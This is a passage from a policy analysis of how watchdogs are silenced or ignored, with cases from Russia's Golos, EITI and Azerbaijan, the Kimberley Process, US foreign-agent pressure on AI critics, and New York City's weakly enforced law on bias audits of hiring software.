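Republicans in Congress have since turned to opponents of AI data centres. Senator Tom Cotton asked for an investigation in June 2026, and six House members raised the same concern in a letter of 21 July (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026), which is also a partisan document. They relied heavily on Fox News and reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, but they also cited OpenAI's finding that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. Some of the foreign interference they describe is therefore probably real. But they went far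 beyond that evidence in asking whether any organisation advocating on AI infrastructure or export controls should register.

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department published a general warning that unregistered foreign agents risk civil and criminal penalties. The law firm Wiley described it the same day in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), and Aaron and Hickey (2026) treated it as an unusual step in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*. Two days before the warning, President Trump had written of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. In *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, Klippenstein (2026) inferred from the timing that AI's critics were the target. The department named nobody, did not mention AI and promised to respect free speech, as Hampton (2026) acknowledged in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors'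 as his DOJ threatens prison*.

The Justice Department brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2016, according to a speech by Hickey, then one of its senior officials. But a presidential memorandum of September 2025 made non-governmental organisations a priority, the legal site FARA.us reports. An AI policy group that receives a senator's letter will probably never face a judge, but it may have to hire a specialist lawyer and reassure every donor, while the senator spends some staff time and may get a headline.

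### Travel bans on European campaigners

In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country over their work on online speech. One was Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, which X had sued. Another was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who played a leading role in creating the Digital Services Act. The others lead the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers, and HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused all five of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American opinions.

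The accusation fits Breton best, because he had held public office and had warned Musk in 2024 about X's duties under a law that carries heavy fines. The campaigners had no regulatory power. They published research, reported posts and tried to persuade advertisers to stay away from certain sites. People who lose income that way have a reason to be angry, but the advertisers were free to ignore the campaigners.

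Four of the five could no longer visit the United States, where most of the companies they study are based. Ahmed stood to lose much more because he lived there as a permanent resident with his family. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The United States needed no trial to impose the bans, which drew some protests from European governments. Such bans are especially effective against embedded AI assessors, because even a foreign evaluator with a good contract cannot work inside a San Francisco office if she cannot enter the country.

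### How Russia closed Golos

Golos, Russia's only independent nationwide election monitor, survived for 12 years after the Justice Ministry first labelled it a foreign agent in 2013. Russian officials defended the foreign agent law as a way to tell the public who pays for political work, the same justification given for the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Golos had taken American grants but said it had stopped before the law took effect. Some members of the original Golos Association then founded a movement with the same name and continued monitoring, and the association soon ceased to exist. In August 2021 the ministry labelled the movement a foreign agent too.

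The label scares off donors and partners, but it does not make observing elections a crime. Prosecutors used a different law for that. In September 2021 Russia declared the European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations (ENEMO) "undesirable", a designation that makes it a crime to take part in its work. Police arrested Grigory Melkonyants, a co-chair of Golos, in August 2023 and accused him of organising ENEMO's activities. He had spent about 21 months in custody when a court sentenced him to five years in a penal colony in May 2025.

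The evidence for the charge looks poor. Meduza's *Independent Russian election-monitoring group Golos shuts down* reports that the Golos association no longer existed when Russia banned ENEMO, and that the Golos movement was not affiliated with the network. Connor (2025), in *Russia's top independent election monitor Golos shuts down*, notes that Golos repeatedly denied the accusation. The government had never declared Golos itself undesirable, but the verdict treated Golos and ENEMO as one organisation. Anyone who worked with Golos, or had only asked it for legal advice, could therefore face the same charge. Golos closed on 8 July 2025 and told people in Russia to delete anything they had ever shared from its website.

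When Russia lost the election watchdog Golos, it lost practical services as well as critical reports. Meduza's *Losing Golos* describes the courses, manuals and workshops in which Golos taught observers how to document violations and file complaints. Many regional groups had grown out of that training. The hotline and the lawyers' advice also ended. The "Map of Violations", a website where anyone could report an irregularity, had collected tens of thousands of reports since 2011. Volunteers sorted them and turned the serious ones into official complaints. Golos also took down an archive with analyses of election law going back to 1988.

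Exiled analysts could still estimate fake votes in the 2026 Duma election from published results, but they could not replace the map of reported violations. In September 2024 the map received 655 reports from 42 regions. One alleged that the director of a gas company in Chelyabinsk had ordered employees to vote online and bring proof, an order that analysts could not have discovered by comparing turnout.

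An analyst abroad also cannot see what happens inside a polling station. In Barnaul in 2012, observers noticed that some voters had slips of paper in their passports. The slips marked them as people voting at several polling stations. When the observers challenged one of these voters, an official grabbed the slip and swallowed it on camera.

Losing Golos also had drawbacks for the Kremlin, though apparently ones it could accept. A member of the Central Election Commission attended a Golos forum as recently as 2017, so some officials once saw a use for the group. Without Golos, the government has no independent national observers whose approval would convince a sceptic, and it knows less about what its own local officials are doing.

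### Why it is cheap to silence the only watchdog

Suppose the invented welfare ministry is hiding a scandal, and each of *n* watchdogs has a chance *p* of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Silencing one of them lowers that chance by

*p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *p* is 50% and exposure would do the minister $10 million worth of damage, the figures are:

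| Watchdogs | Chance of exposure | What silencing one is worth to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5 million |
| 2 | 75% | $2.5 million |
| 5 | 97% | about $310,000 |
| 10 | 99.9% | about $10,000 |

Suppose harassing a watchdog group costs the minister $20,000 and silences it 80% of the time. If the group is the only watchdog, the attack is worth the money, because it cuts the chance of exposure from 50% to 10%. Attacking one of ten makes no sense, and attacking all ten would cost $200,000 and still leave about a 65% chance of exposure. Ten attacks are also much harder to pass off as routine.

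Real watchdogs are less independent than this, because fear spreads among them. Golos had people all over Russia, but its branches shared a name and a co-chair, and one verdict closed them all, so they count as a single watchdog here. Groups with different funders, lawyers and home countries are closer to being separate watchdogs, but even they may all go quiet if the first prosecution is frightening enough.

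### What has protected watchdogs

Laws against SLAPPs have the clearest record. California's lets a defendant ask a judge early in the case to strike a claim based on protected speech. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has some prospect of success, and a plaintiff who fails generally pays the defendant's legal fees. CCDH used this law to get X's case dismissed before trial. California is one of 39 American states with such laws. A European Union directive adds similar protection in cross-border civil cases, and member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law.

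The protection in California has become slightly weaker. According to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025), a defendant in federal court who loses such a motion can no longer appeal immediately. The defendant may have to pay for years of litigation before a higher court corrects a mistaken ruling. The laws also don't protect against prosecutors, and they were little use to the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, because OpenAI had not sued them. The nonprofits had to rely on the ordinary rules against excessive demands for documents, which work well for people who have lawyers.

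Paying for the lawyer is therefore often the most useful help. Without free counsel, Encode would probably have given in to OpenAI's demands instead of objecting to them. But getting free help takes luck, and the Midas Project's failure to find an insurer suggests that the market will not protect those who need it most. Reporters Shield, a nonprofit scheme that started in 2023, spreads the risk by charging news outlets a yearly fee and defending members who are sued over their reporting. It depended on a single government for its early money, which came from USAID, an agency that has since closed.

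Working from abroad protects watchdogs whom courts at home would not. Amnesty's international staff could investigate Telangana's software years after the Indian branch had closed, and exiled Russian outlets can publish work that would get their journalists imprisoned in Moscow. But watchdogs abroad still need records or sources inside the country, and relatives who stay behind may be at risk. Official status has given watchdogs much less protection. The Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors points out that United Nations and European bodies recognise election observers as human rights defenders, but this recognition did not keep Melkonyants out of prison.

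Anonymity can protect the people who stay, but it somewhat reduces their influence. Meduza expects Russian activists to hide their identities more carefully and, as a result, to find it harder to spread their projects. Readers also have less reason to trust a report when they cannot tell who wrote it. This matters less if the evidence can be checked without trusting its author, as Venezuela's tally sheets could.

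A watchdog can hide its sources more easily than its authors, provided it plans ahead. Johnston risked having to give OpenAI the names of former employees only because he had them on file. A group that never records its sources' names has no such records to surrender, but it has to start doing this before a subpoena arrives, since destroying documents afterwards can be a crime.

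## Seats for civil society in oil, mining and diamond schemes

Hiding sources and working from abroad can keep a watchdog going, but they don't make its government more tolerant. Some international schemes have tried to change how governments treat watchdogs by giving NGOs a formal seat and making the NGOs' freedom a condition of a government's membership. A government that wants the scheme's approval then has to tolerate critics it would rather ignore or jail. Two of these schemes, one for oil and mining revenues and the other for rough diamonds, have run for more than twenty years.

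### Comparing what companies pay with what the state receives

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is a voluntary scheme for countries that produce oil, gas or minerals. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the revenues the EITI targets come to about $3.5 trillion a year.

In each member country, oil and mining companies report what they paid the state, and the state reports what it received. An independent administrator compares the figures. If a company reports paying $100 million and the treasury reports receiving $92 million, somebody has to explain the $8 million difference, which may come from a late payment, a mistake or theft.

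Comparing what companies say they paid with what governments say they received can't detect a bad deal. If a company bribes a minister to cut its tax from $150 million to $100 million, both sides will truthfully report $100 million. Exposing the problem takes someone who knows what similar companies pay elsewhere and is free to say so. EITI's later rules on publishing contracts and companies' real owners help, but someone still has to read the disclosures.

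In each country that joins the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a national group with members from government, companies and civil society decides what the reports cover and supervises the work. Each side should choose its own members. In a process called validation, EITI's staff gather evidence on each country, an independent validator reviews it, and an international board drawn from the same three sides judges the country. If the board votes, a proposal needs support from at least a third of each side's members, so the civil society members can block it if they vote together.

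EITI's *Protocol* on civil society sets out five tests. The board considers whether activists can speak about the scheme without reprisal, operate (including registering and receiving money), communicate with one another, take an effective part in the national group, and use the results in public debate. If a country fails, the board can write to its government, send a mission, demand changes, or suspend or expel the country.

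The tests protect only people "substantively involved in the EITI process", which, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space*, includes activists without a seat in the national group. But when someone reports a restriction, the board looks for a direct link to EITI's work. An accountant jailed for analysing oil revenues would probably have a case, while a blogger jailed for writing about torture would not.

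### How Azerbaijan made NGOs' work impossible

Azerbaijan was once EITI's model member. It committed to the scheme in 2003, and in 2009 became the first country the board found compliant with all the rules.

Then its government cracked down on the NGOs. Human Rights Watch (2014) reported that it had imprisoned at least 40 journalists, activists and human rights defenders in the two years to August 2014, on charges ranging from hooliganism to treason. That October, Human Rights Watch (2014) found that the authorities had frozen the bank accounts of most groups in the national EITI coalition, and that independent groups had stopped all their EITI work. Civil society representatives still had their seats but could not pay for an analysis of the figures.

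Much of the pressure came through paperwork. EITI's *Azerbaijan* (2017), an assessment by its staff, describes an official extract that an NGO needed to open a bank account or sign a grant agreement. The justice ministry said it very rarely refused one and had processed 582 requests in 2015. One coalition member was refused all seven times it applied in 2014, and at least five members had failed to get the document. Both accounts could be true, because five refusals among 582 requests would be less than 1% but could still disable a coalition if they went to groups it depended on.

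The ministry also had to register every grant. In September 2014 it refused one because of a clause about returning misused money to the donor. It accepted the same application when the NGO resubmitted it in February 2016. Another member said a state council had offered the equivalent of $5,000 for a project that the ministry would easily register, while the ministry rejected similar projects with other funding. One donor cancelled more than €6 million in grants because of the new rules.

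Officials argued that grants were tax-free, that some had paid for terrorism, and that the state wanted to avoid funding the same activity twice. A government can reasonably want to know where tax-free money goes, but it could find out by requiring grants to be reported, without having the power to refuse them.

### What the threat of suspension achieved

In April 2015 the EITI board demoted Azerbaijan from compliant member to candidate. It demanded that NGOs in the scheme be able to use their funding and speak freely, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). A month later, according to allegations that the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders put to the government, prosecutors searched the Economic Research Centre, led by the economist Gubad Ibadoghlu, and seized its financial records and those of the EITI coalition.

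The government later made some concessions. Turan's *Experts on the decision of EITI* quotes a coalition member, Ogtay Gyulalyev, as saying that the authorities had unfrozen some members' accounts and lifted a travel ban shortly before the board's October 2016 meeting. On 21 October, five days before the board's decision, the president signed a decree to simplify the registration of foreign grants. The timing suggests that the threat had some effect.

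The benefits mostly went to people within EITI's reach. The UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders noted that many other NGOs' accounts were still frozen after the coalition's members had regained access to theirs. A government can satisfy a scheme like this by sparing the dozen or so people whose treatment the scheme monitors. This protection still matters a lot to those people, and Gyulalyev's coalition had urged the board not to demote Azerbaijan further, perhaps because its members feared losing the one outside body that asked about them.

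EITI's *Board decision on the Validation of Azerbaijan* (2016) kept the country as a candidate but required it to meet three conditions or be suspended. Azerbaijan had to stop requiring the extract, stop requiring NGOs to register grants with the ministry, and stop requiring foreign donors to get an official opinion on each grant's purpose.

In January 2017 the government cut the number of documents NGOs had to submit, gave them 30 days instead of 15 to do so, and gave the finance ministry seven days instead of 15 to deliver its opinion. It kept all three requirements. A few NGOs and donors tested the new system with small grants and received no answer by the deadlines.

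EITI's staff had also made mistakes about the law. They said NGOs had to obtain an extract every two years, but the law required one only after certain changes, such as the election of a new chair, which most NGOs held every two years. They also said, wrongly, that a donor and an NGO both had to register the same grant. The staff corrected these errors and reached the same conclusion, but the errors let the government complain that EITI was asking it to repeal rules that didn't exist.

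The board suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017, and Azerbaijan left almost immediately. According to Report.az, the board also suspended Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Solomon Islands at the same meeting.

### Why Azerbaijan could afford to leave

Shahmar Movsumov, who ran Azerbaijan's oil fund, said EITI had drifted from its mandate, bne IntelliNews reported. He had a point if EITI's only purpose was to publish figures, since its board had praised Azerbaijan for reporting on time. But figures are of little use if nobody can safely discuss them. Dyveke Rogan, an EITI policy director, answered that NGOs must be able to ask questions to hold governments and companies to account.

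Azerbaijan also had good reason to doubt that leaving would do it much harm. It was building its part of the Southern Gas Corridor, a $40 billion chain of pipelines to Europe. Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors* predicted that international lenders would have to choose between their human rights promises and a geopolitically important energy project.

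Two public banks financed the pipeline after Azerbaijan withdrew from EITI. Executives at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which has a mandate to promote democracy, had called EITI status an important factor in a planned $500 million loan. But after the withdrawal, the bank's president, Suma Chakrabarti, criticised EITI's criteria in an interview in Turan's *EBRD Pushes on With Azerbaijan Gas Loan After Transparency Rift*. The bank approved the loan in October 2017, as Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Gets US$500 Million Loan for Gas Transportation* (2017) records. The European Investment Bank added €932 million for the Turkish section in March 2018, according to Bankwatch's *EIB finances Controversial Turkish-Azerbaijani gas pipeline* (2018).

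Even a refusal of the EBRD loan would have done only moderate harm. The loan was 1.25% of the corridor's cost, and the state company behind Azerbaijan's share had already borrowed $1.5 billion from international lenders and sold $2 billion of bonds. If replacing the loan had added a percentage point of interest, the extra cost would have been $5 million a year. Free access to foreign grants would have given the government's critics money it didn't control, and a government that had jailed dozens of them was unlikely to allow that to save $5 million a year. EITI could get a bank account unfrozen, because the government could freeze it again later, but EITI could not get the law changed.

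The EITI board also weakened its own threats. In 2010 it refused to admit Ethiopia while a law restricting NGOs was in force, but in 2014 it admitted the country with the law still in force. Azerbaijan left the scheme in March 2017, and the United States stopped carrying it out at home that November, so Azerbaijan was hardly isolated.

The people who had done EITI's work were no safer after Azerbaijan left. Azerbaijan arrested Ibadoghlu in July 2023, held him for nine months, then confined him to his home. He reached Germany for medical treatment on 29 September 2026 after the two governments made a deal, but the charges against him still stand, according to Reynoso (2026) in *Dr. Gubad Ibadoghlu, Economist, Human Rights and Environmental Defender is Free*, published by a campaign group that had lobbied for his release. The same month, a court in Baku gave Galib Bayramov, who chairs the Economic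 Research Centre, an eight-year suspended sentence, according to Vesti.az's *Экономист Галиб Байрамов приговорен к 8 годам*. Staying in EITI might not have protected either man, since much of the crackdown happened while Azerbaijan was a member.

### More disclosure, but little sign of less corruption

Azerbaijan is only one case, and EITI might do better elsewhere. *Has the EITI been successful?* (Lujala, Rustad and Le Billon, 2017) reviewed 50 evaluations and concluded that EITI had spread the idea that resource revenues should be public, established a standard and made disclosure routine. It found much less evidence on how joining would lead to development. The academic version is *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative Been a Success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2016). 3ie, the evaluation nonprofit, lists it as covering 45 evaluations and gives it a low confidence rating.

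Disclosure is the easiest effect to establish, because anyone can count the reports that governments publish and check whether they had published the same figures before. Corruption is much harder to measure, because most studies rely on indexes that combine the opinions of experts and business people, who may rate a country as less corrupt simply because it joined a transparency scheme.

*Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) tracked eight indicators, including corruption, the rule of law, foreign investment and income per person, from 1996 to 2014 in the first 16 countries to reach full compliance. On most indicators, these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and no better than other countries. But most had been compliant for only a few years by 2014, which is a short time to change a country's income.

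Villar and Papyrakis (2017) were more positive about Zambia. They built a "synthetic" Zambia, a weighted average of other countries whose corruption scores had moved like Zambia's before it joined EITI, and found that the real Zambia became less corrupt than the synthetic one after joining. This is a better comparison than a simple before-and-after, though it covers one country and still relies on perceptions of corruption. Hardly any research traces a published payment to a clinic or school, so nobody can say with much confidence whether EITI has changed how governments spend the money, let alone raised living standards.

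Countries choose whether to join, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Suppose 40 of 100 countries are already reforming, and their corruption scores will improve by 10 points whether or not they join EITI, while the other 60 will not improve at all. Thirty of the reformers and ten of the others join. Members then improve by 30 × 10 ÷ 40 = 7.5 points on average and non-members by 10 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7. EITI would appear to raise scores by almost 6 points even though it had no effect.

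The bias can also go the other way, if governments with terrible reputations join to impress lenders. Members can also leave, as Azerbaijan did, so a study of only current members would omit it. No one can assign countries to EITI by lottery, the way researchers in Ghana chose where to send election observers.

### Diamonds from Marange

The Kimberley Process, which started in 2003, has a much stronger hold on its members than EITI does. It certifies rough diamonds and bars members from trading them with countries outside the scheme. More than 75 countries take part, including nearly all the important producers and buyers, so a government that left would lose most of its legal customers. A government that left EITI could sell its oil as before.

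But the Kimberley Process has much narrower rules. They define conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to pay for wars against legitimate governments, so the term doesn't cover diamonds linked to killings by a government's own soldiers.

This happened at Marange, a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe. The army seized it in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness. That British NGO had exposed the blood diamond trade in 1998 and helped found the Kimberley Process. Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* describes Marange as infamous for the government's abuses of illegal miners. In late 2009 the Kimberley Process halted exports from Marange and appointed a monitor to decide when the exports met its standards.

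The monitor needed local information. Farai Maguwu, who ran a small research centre in Mutare, near the diamond field, documented abuses there, and he met the monitor in May 2010. Within days police raided his home, and in June they arrested him and accused him of passing on information that harmed the state. A scheme that depends on local watchdogs can therefore endanger them just by having its monitor meet them.

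A court released him on bail on 12 July 2010, after more than five weeks in custody. Two days later, diamond officials and campaigners met in St Petersburg, where Zimbabwe got permission for two supervised sales. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October. The case had become an embarrassment in the talks, and Zimbabwe badly wanted to export, though the timing doesn't prove that it released him to get the deal. Azerbaijan faced no such pressure, because it could pump gas without a certificate. Even so, Zimbabwe conceded only one man's freedom and kept control of the diamond field.

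### Decisions that any government can block

The Kimberley Process decides by consensus. Only governments are full members, and any one of them can veto a proposal. The diamond industry and a coalition of NGOs attend as observers, who can speak and join inspections but can't veto anything. There were about 50 members in 2011, counting the European Union as one. If each had only a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance of agreement would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Several governments would be much more likely than 2% to object to a proposal to widen the definition of conflict diamonds.

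Requiring consensus also keeps existing rules in place, which helped the NGOs for a while because Western governments that shared their concerns could keep refusing to approve Marange's exports. But at a meeting in Kinshasa in June 2011, the Congolese chair announced that exports could go ahead despite those governments' objections. Global Witness (2011) reported that the NGO coalition walked out in protest at the scheme's failure to deal with human rights abuses. In November the members agreed to let two companies at Marange export diamonds.

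Global Witness left the scheme on 5 December. According to Ford (2011), it left because the scheme had not dealt with conflict diamonds from Ivory Coast, had not acted when Venezuela openly broke its rules, and had not stopped diamonds from fuelling violence and corruption in Zimbabwe.

### Leaving and staying

The best reason for a watchdog to leave a certification scheme is that its presence makes the certificate more believable. Global Witness complained that most consumers still could not be sure where their diamonds came from, but a shopper who heard that the leading campaigners against blood diamonds took part in the scheme would have had some reason to trust it. By staying, Global Witness risked lending credibility to a flawed scheme, as a low-quality monitor can to a flawed election, however honest its reports were.

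The World Diamond Council's president, Eli Izhakoff, replied that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. His industry benefits from NGOs' participation, but he was right that observers learn from taking part. They see inspection reports and hear which governments object to what, and someone like Maguwu can reach officials through them.

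Fair Jewelry Action's *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That* makes a more disinterested argument for staying. It accepts 99% of Global Witness's criticism but calls the scheme ineffective rather than outdated. The scheme still has real powers. UN peacekeeping in Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo was costing $2.4 billion a year, so if certification makes it even slightly harder to finance the next war, giving up on it could lead to more such costs.

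Neither choice has worked very well. The narrow definition remained in place for more than a decade after Global Witness left, and the NGOs that stayed couldn't change it either. Leaving harmed Global Witness's work less than it might have, because it kept working with the coalition (Global Witness, 2011). It could attack the scheme from outside while its allies kept their access. A country with one competent watchdog can't split the work this way. If that watchdog leaves, nobody remains to read the documents, and if it stays, nobody outside knows enough to say that the scheme has failed. It should at least announce beforehand what would make it leave, because threatening to resign has little effect after the decision has been made.

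### Seats on AI bodies

AI bodies that offer civil society a seat mostly give it less power than EITI does. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates an advisory forum with members from industry, small firms, academia and civil society. The European Commission appoints them for two-year terms. They can write opinions for the Commission and for the board of national officials that coordinates enforcement, but both can ignore those opinions.

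The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental AI principles in 2019. A coalition of NGOs chooses its own representatives to the OECD's digital policy committees, which is a better way to keep them independent. But only governments can block a decision there, and the principles aren't binding.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints on the secretary-general's recommendation. They serve as individual experts and don't represent NGOs, and they aren't allowed to use their reports to tell governments what to do.

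The closest parallel to Global Witness is Access Now, a digital-rights group that belonged to the Partnership on AI. Large technology companies founded the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice, and NGOs soon joined. Access Now resigned in October 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change how the companies behaved. Baidu, the first Chinese member, had left a few months earlier and lost little beyond its membership.

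| Scheme | Who chooses the civil society members | Can they block a decision? | What a government or company loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITI | NGOs, if the government lets them | Yes, on the international board, if they stick together | Reputation and perhaps some loans |
| Kimberley Process | NGOs | No, but any government can | Most of the legal diamond trade |
| EU AI Act advisory forum | The European Commission | No | A voice in the forum; the Act still applies |
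| OECD committees | NGOs | No | Influence and reputation |
| Partnership on AI | The partnership | It makes no binding decisions | Some reputation |

Even a seat with a vote can lose its value if the real decision is made elsewhere. In early 2023, governments negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty moved the drafting into a group that NGOs could not attend. NGOs could still comment at the open meetings, but by then governments had often settled the text.

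The EU has leverage that EITI lacks, because a developer can escape the AI Act only by giving up customers in Europe. But the EU does not use that leverage to protect watchdogs. A company would face no penalty under the Act for suing the NGOs in the Act's advisory forum, and a foreign government could jail its own AI researchers without losing access to the European market.

A seat on an international AI body would give the invented welfare ministry an easy way to look responsible. A scheme could protect the ministry's critics only if it controlled something the ministry needed, such as the loan that paid for the software. The lender would have to write the scheme's conditions into the loan contract, with payments stopping if the ministry broke them. The EBRD had called EITI status important without making it a binding condition, and it lent the money anyway.

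## Turning a finding into a penalty or a repair

A lender can act on a watchdog's finding by stopping its payments. More often the finding goes to a regulator, a court or the organisation at fault, and any of them can ignore it. Venezuela's opposition proved that Nicolás Maduro had lost an election, and he began a new term anyway. Even in rich democracies, where nobody threatens the watchdog, a finding may lead to no penalty or repair because the office responsible has too few staff, too little expertise or other priorities.

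### New York City's law on hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers that use software to score, rank or classify people for a job or a promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. Apart from the fee, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the software's maker. But the employer hires and pays the auditor, so by the stricter definition this is a second-party audit.

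The audit's main result is an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

In the city's worked example, the software advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The published figure might help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

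Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A full year of unlawful use would bring at most $547,500 in fines, which would hurt a small firm but not a bank.

The law also has a large gap. It covers software only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

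In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students and follow-up checks found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

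This study counts the employers that complied with the law but can't show how many broke it, although people often cite it as proof that fewer than 5% of covered employers obeyed. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use the kind of software the law covers, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

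The published audits looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a client who doesn't post an audit risks only a modest fine, while posting a bad one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination.

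A larger search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking and found 116 audits published by early November 2024, including some from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy lost the earlier results. Many audits also lacked race or sex data for a good share of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that including these applicants could have pushed many ratios below 0.8.

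### Two complaints in two years

The city assigned enforcement of the law to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly waited for complaints. The department received two about hiring software in two years, according to a New York State Comptroller audit cited in Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

Nobody should have expected many more complaints. A rejected applicant, like a welfare claimant, can't detect bias from her own case. The notice is supposed to tell her that software was involved, but an employer that ignores the law will probably not send one. "Fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, is therefore least likely to catch the employers that most need scrutiny, because without the notice applicants don't know they have anything to complain about.

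The few people who wanted to complain had trouble getting through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by Timko and Schmidt, consultants who sell help with these audits.

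The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Its most telling part repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. This was in effect a backcheck of the regulator, which did about as badly as Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

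The department got its 32 names from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. So outsiders had detected problems for free and published what they found, and the department still missed most of them. The lists contained only companies that had posted an audit, so an employer that had posted nothing was safer from this review than one that had tried to comply.

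The deterrence condition shows how little such an employer had to fear. Suppose that in a given year it had a 1% chance of provoking a complaint, which seems generous with two complaints in two years. If a quarter of complaints reach the department, and the department spots one violation in 17, the expected fine is at most

0.01 × 0.25 × (1 ÷ 17) × $547,500 ≈ $80.

The calculation stretches the Comptroller's figures, since the 17 were only potential violations and the department might examine a specific complaint more closely. But even if the result is wrong by a factor of ten, no employer would buy an audit to avoid the penalty.

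Accounts differ on why the department did so little. Wright and colleagues say the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The second account seems more accurate, at least for the many checks that need no special power. Anyone can read a company's website, and the department could have asked the city's technology office for help far more often than it did.

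The department's commissioner at the time gave a plainer explanation in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025). She told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. She described an "education-first approach" and noted that there had been few complaints, but did not ask why.

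After the Comptroller's audit, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more help from the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody reports, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations it already knew about. Most of what it accepted would improve how it handles complaints, but it receives only about one a year.

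A new mayor has since given the department more money, more staff and a data analysis division, and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead it. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, predicts much more aggressive enforcement and advises them to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. A council bill introduced in May would add an AI oversight office with its own complaints portal, though the office could only recommend penalties. If Levine's department starts fining employers under Local Law 144, that will be good evidence that the problem was a lack of capacity and will, because the law itself has not changed.

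Other governments may not wait for the result. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's law, which is modelled on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to give notices but does not require bias audits.

### Inspectors who don't know where to look

More staff might not have helped New York's department if it had sent them to the wrong employers. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a regulator inspects more often. The experiment involved the same Gujarat regulator as the one on pollution auditors, but it studied the state's own inspectors, across 960 industrial plants. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose.

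Plants in the group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, so the experiment succeeded by the usual measures of a regulator's work. But the plants complied only slightly more often. An earlier version of the paper, from 2014, explains why the citations had so little effect. The regulator kept its expensive penalties almost entirely for extreme polluters, such as plants emitting at least five times the legal limit, and the extra inspections did not find more of them.

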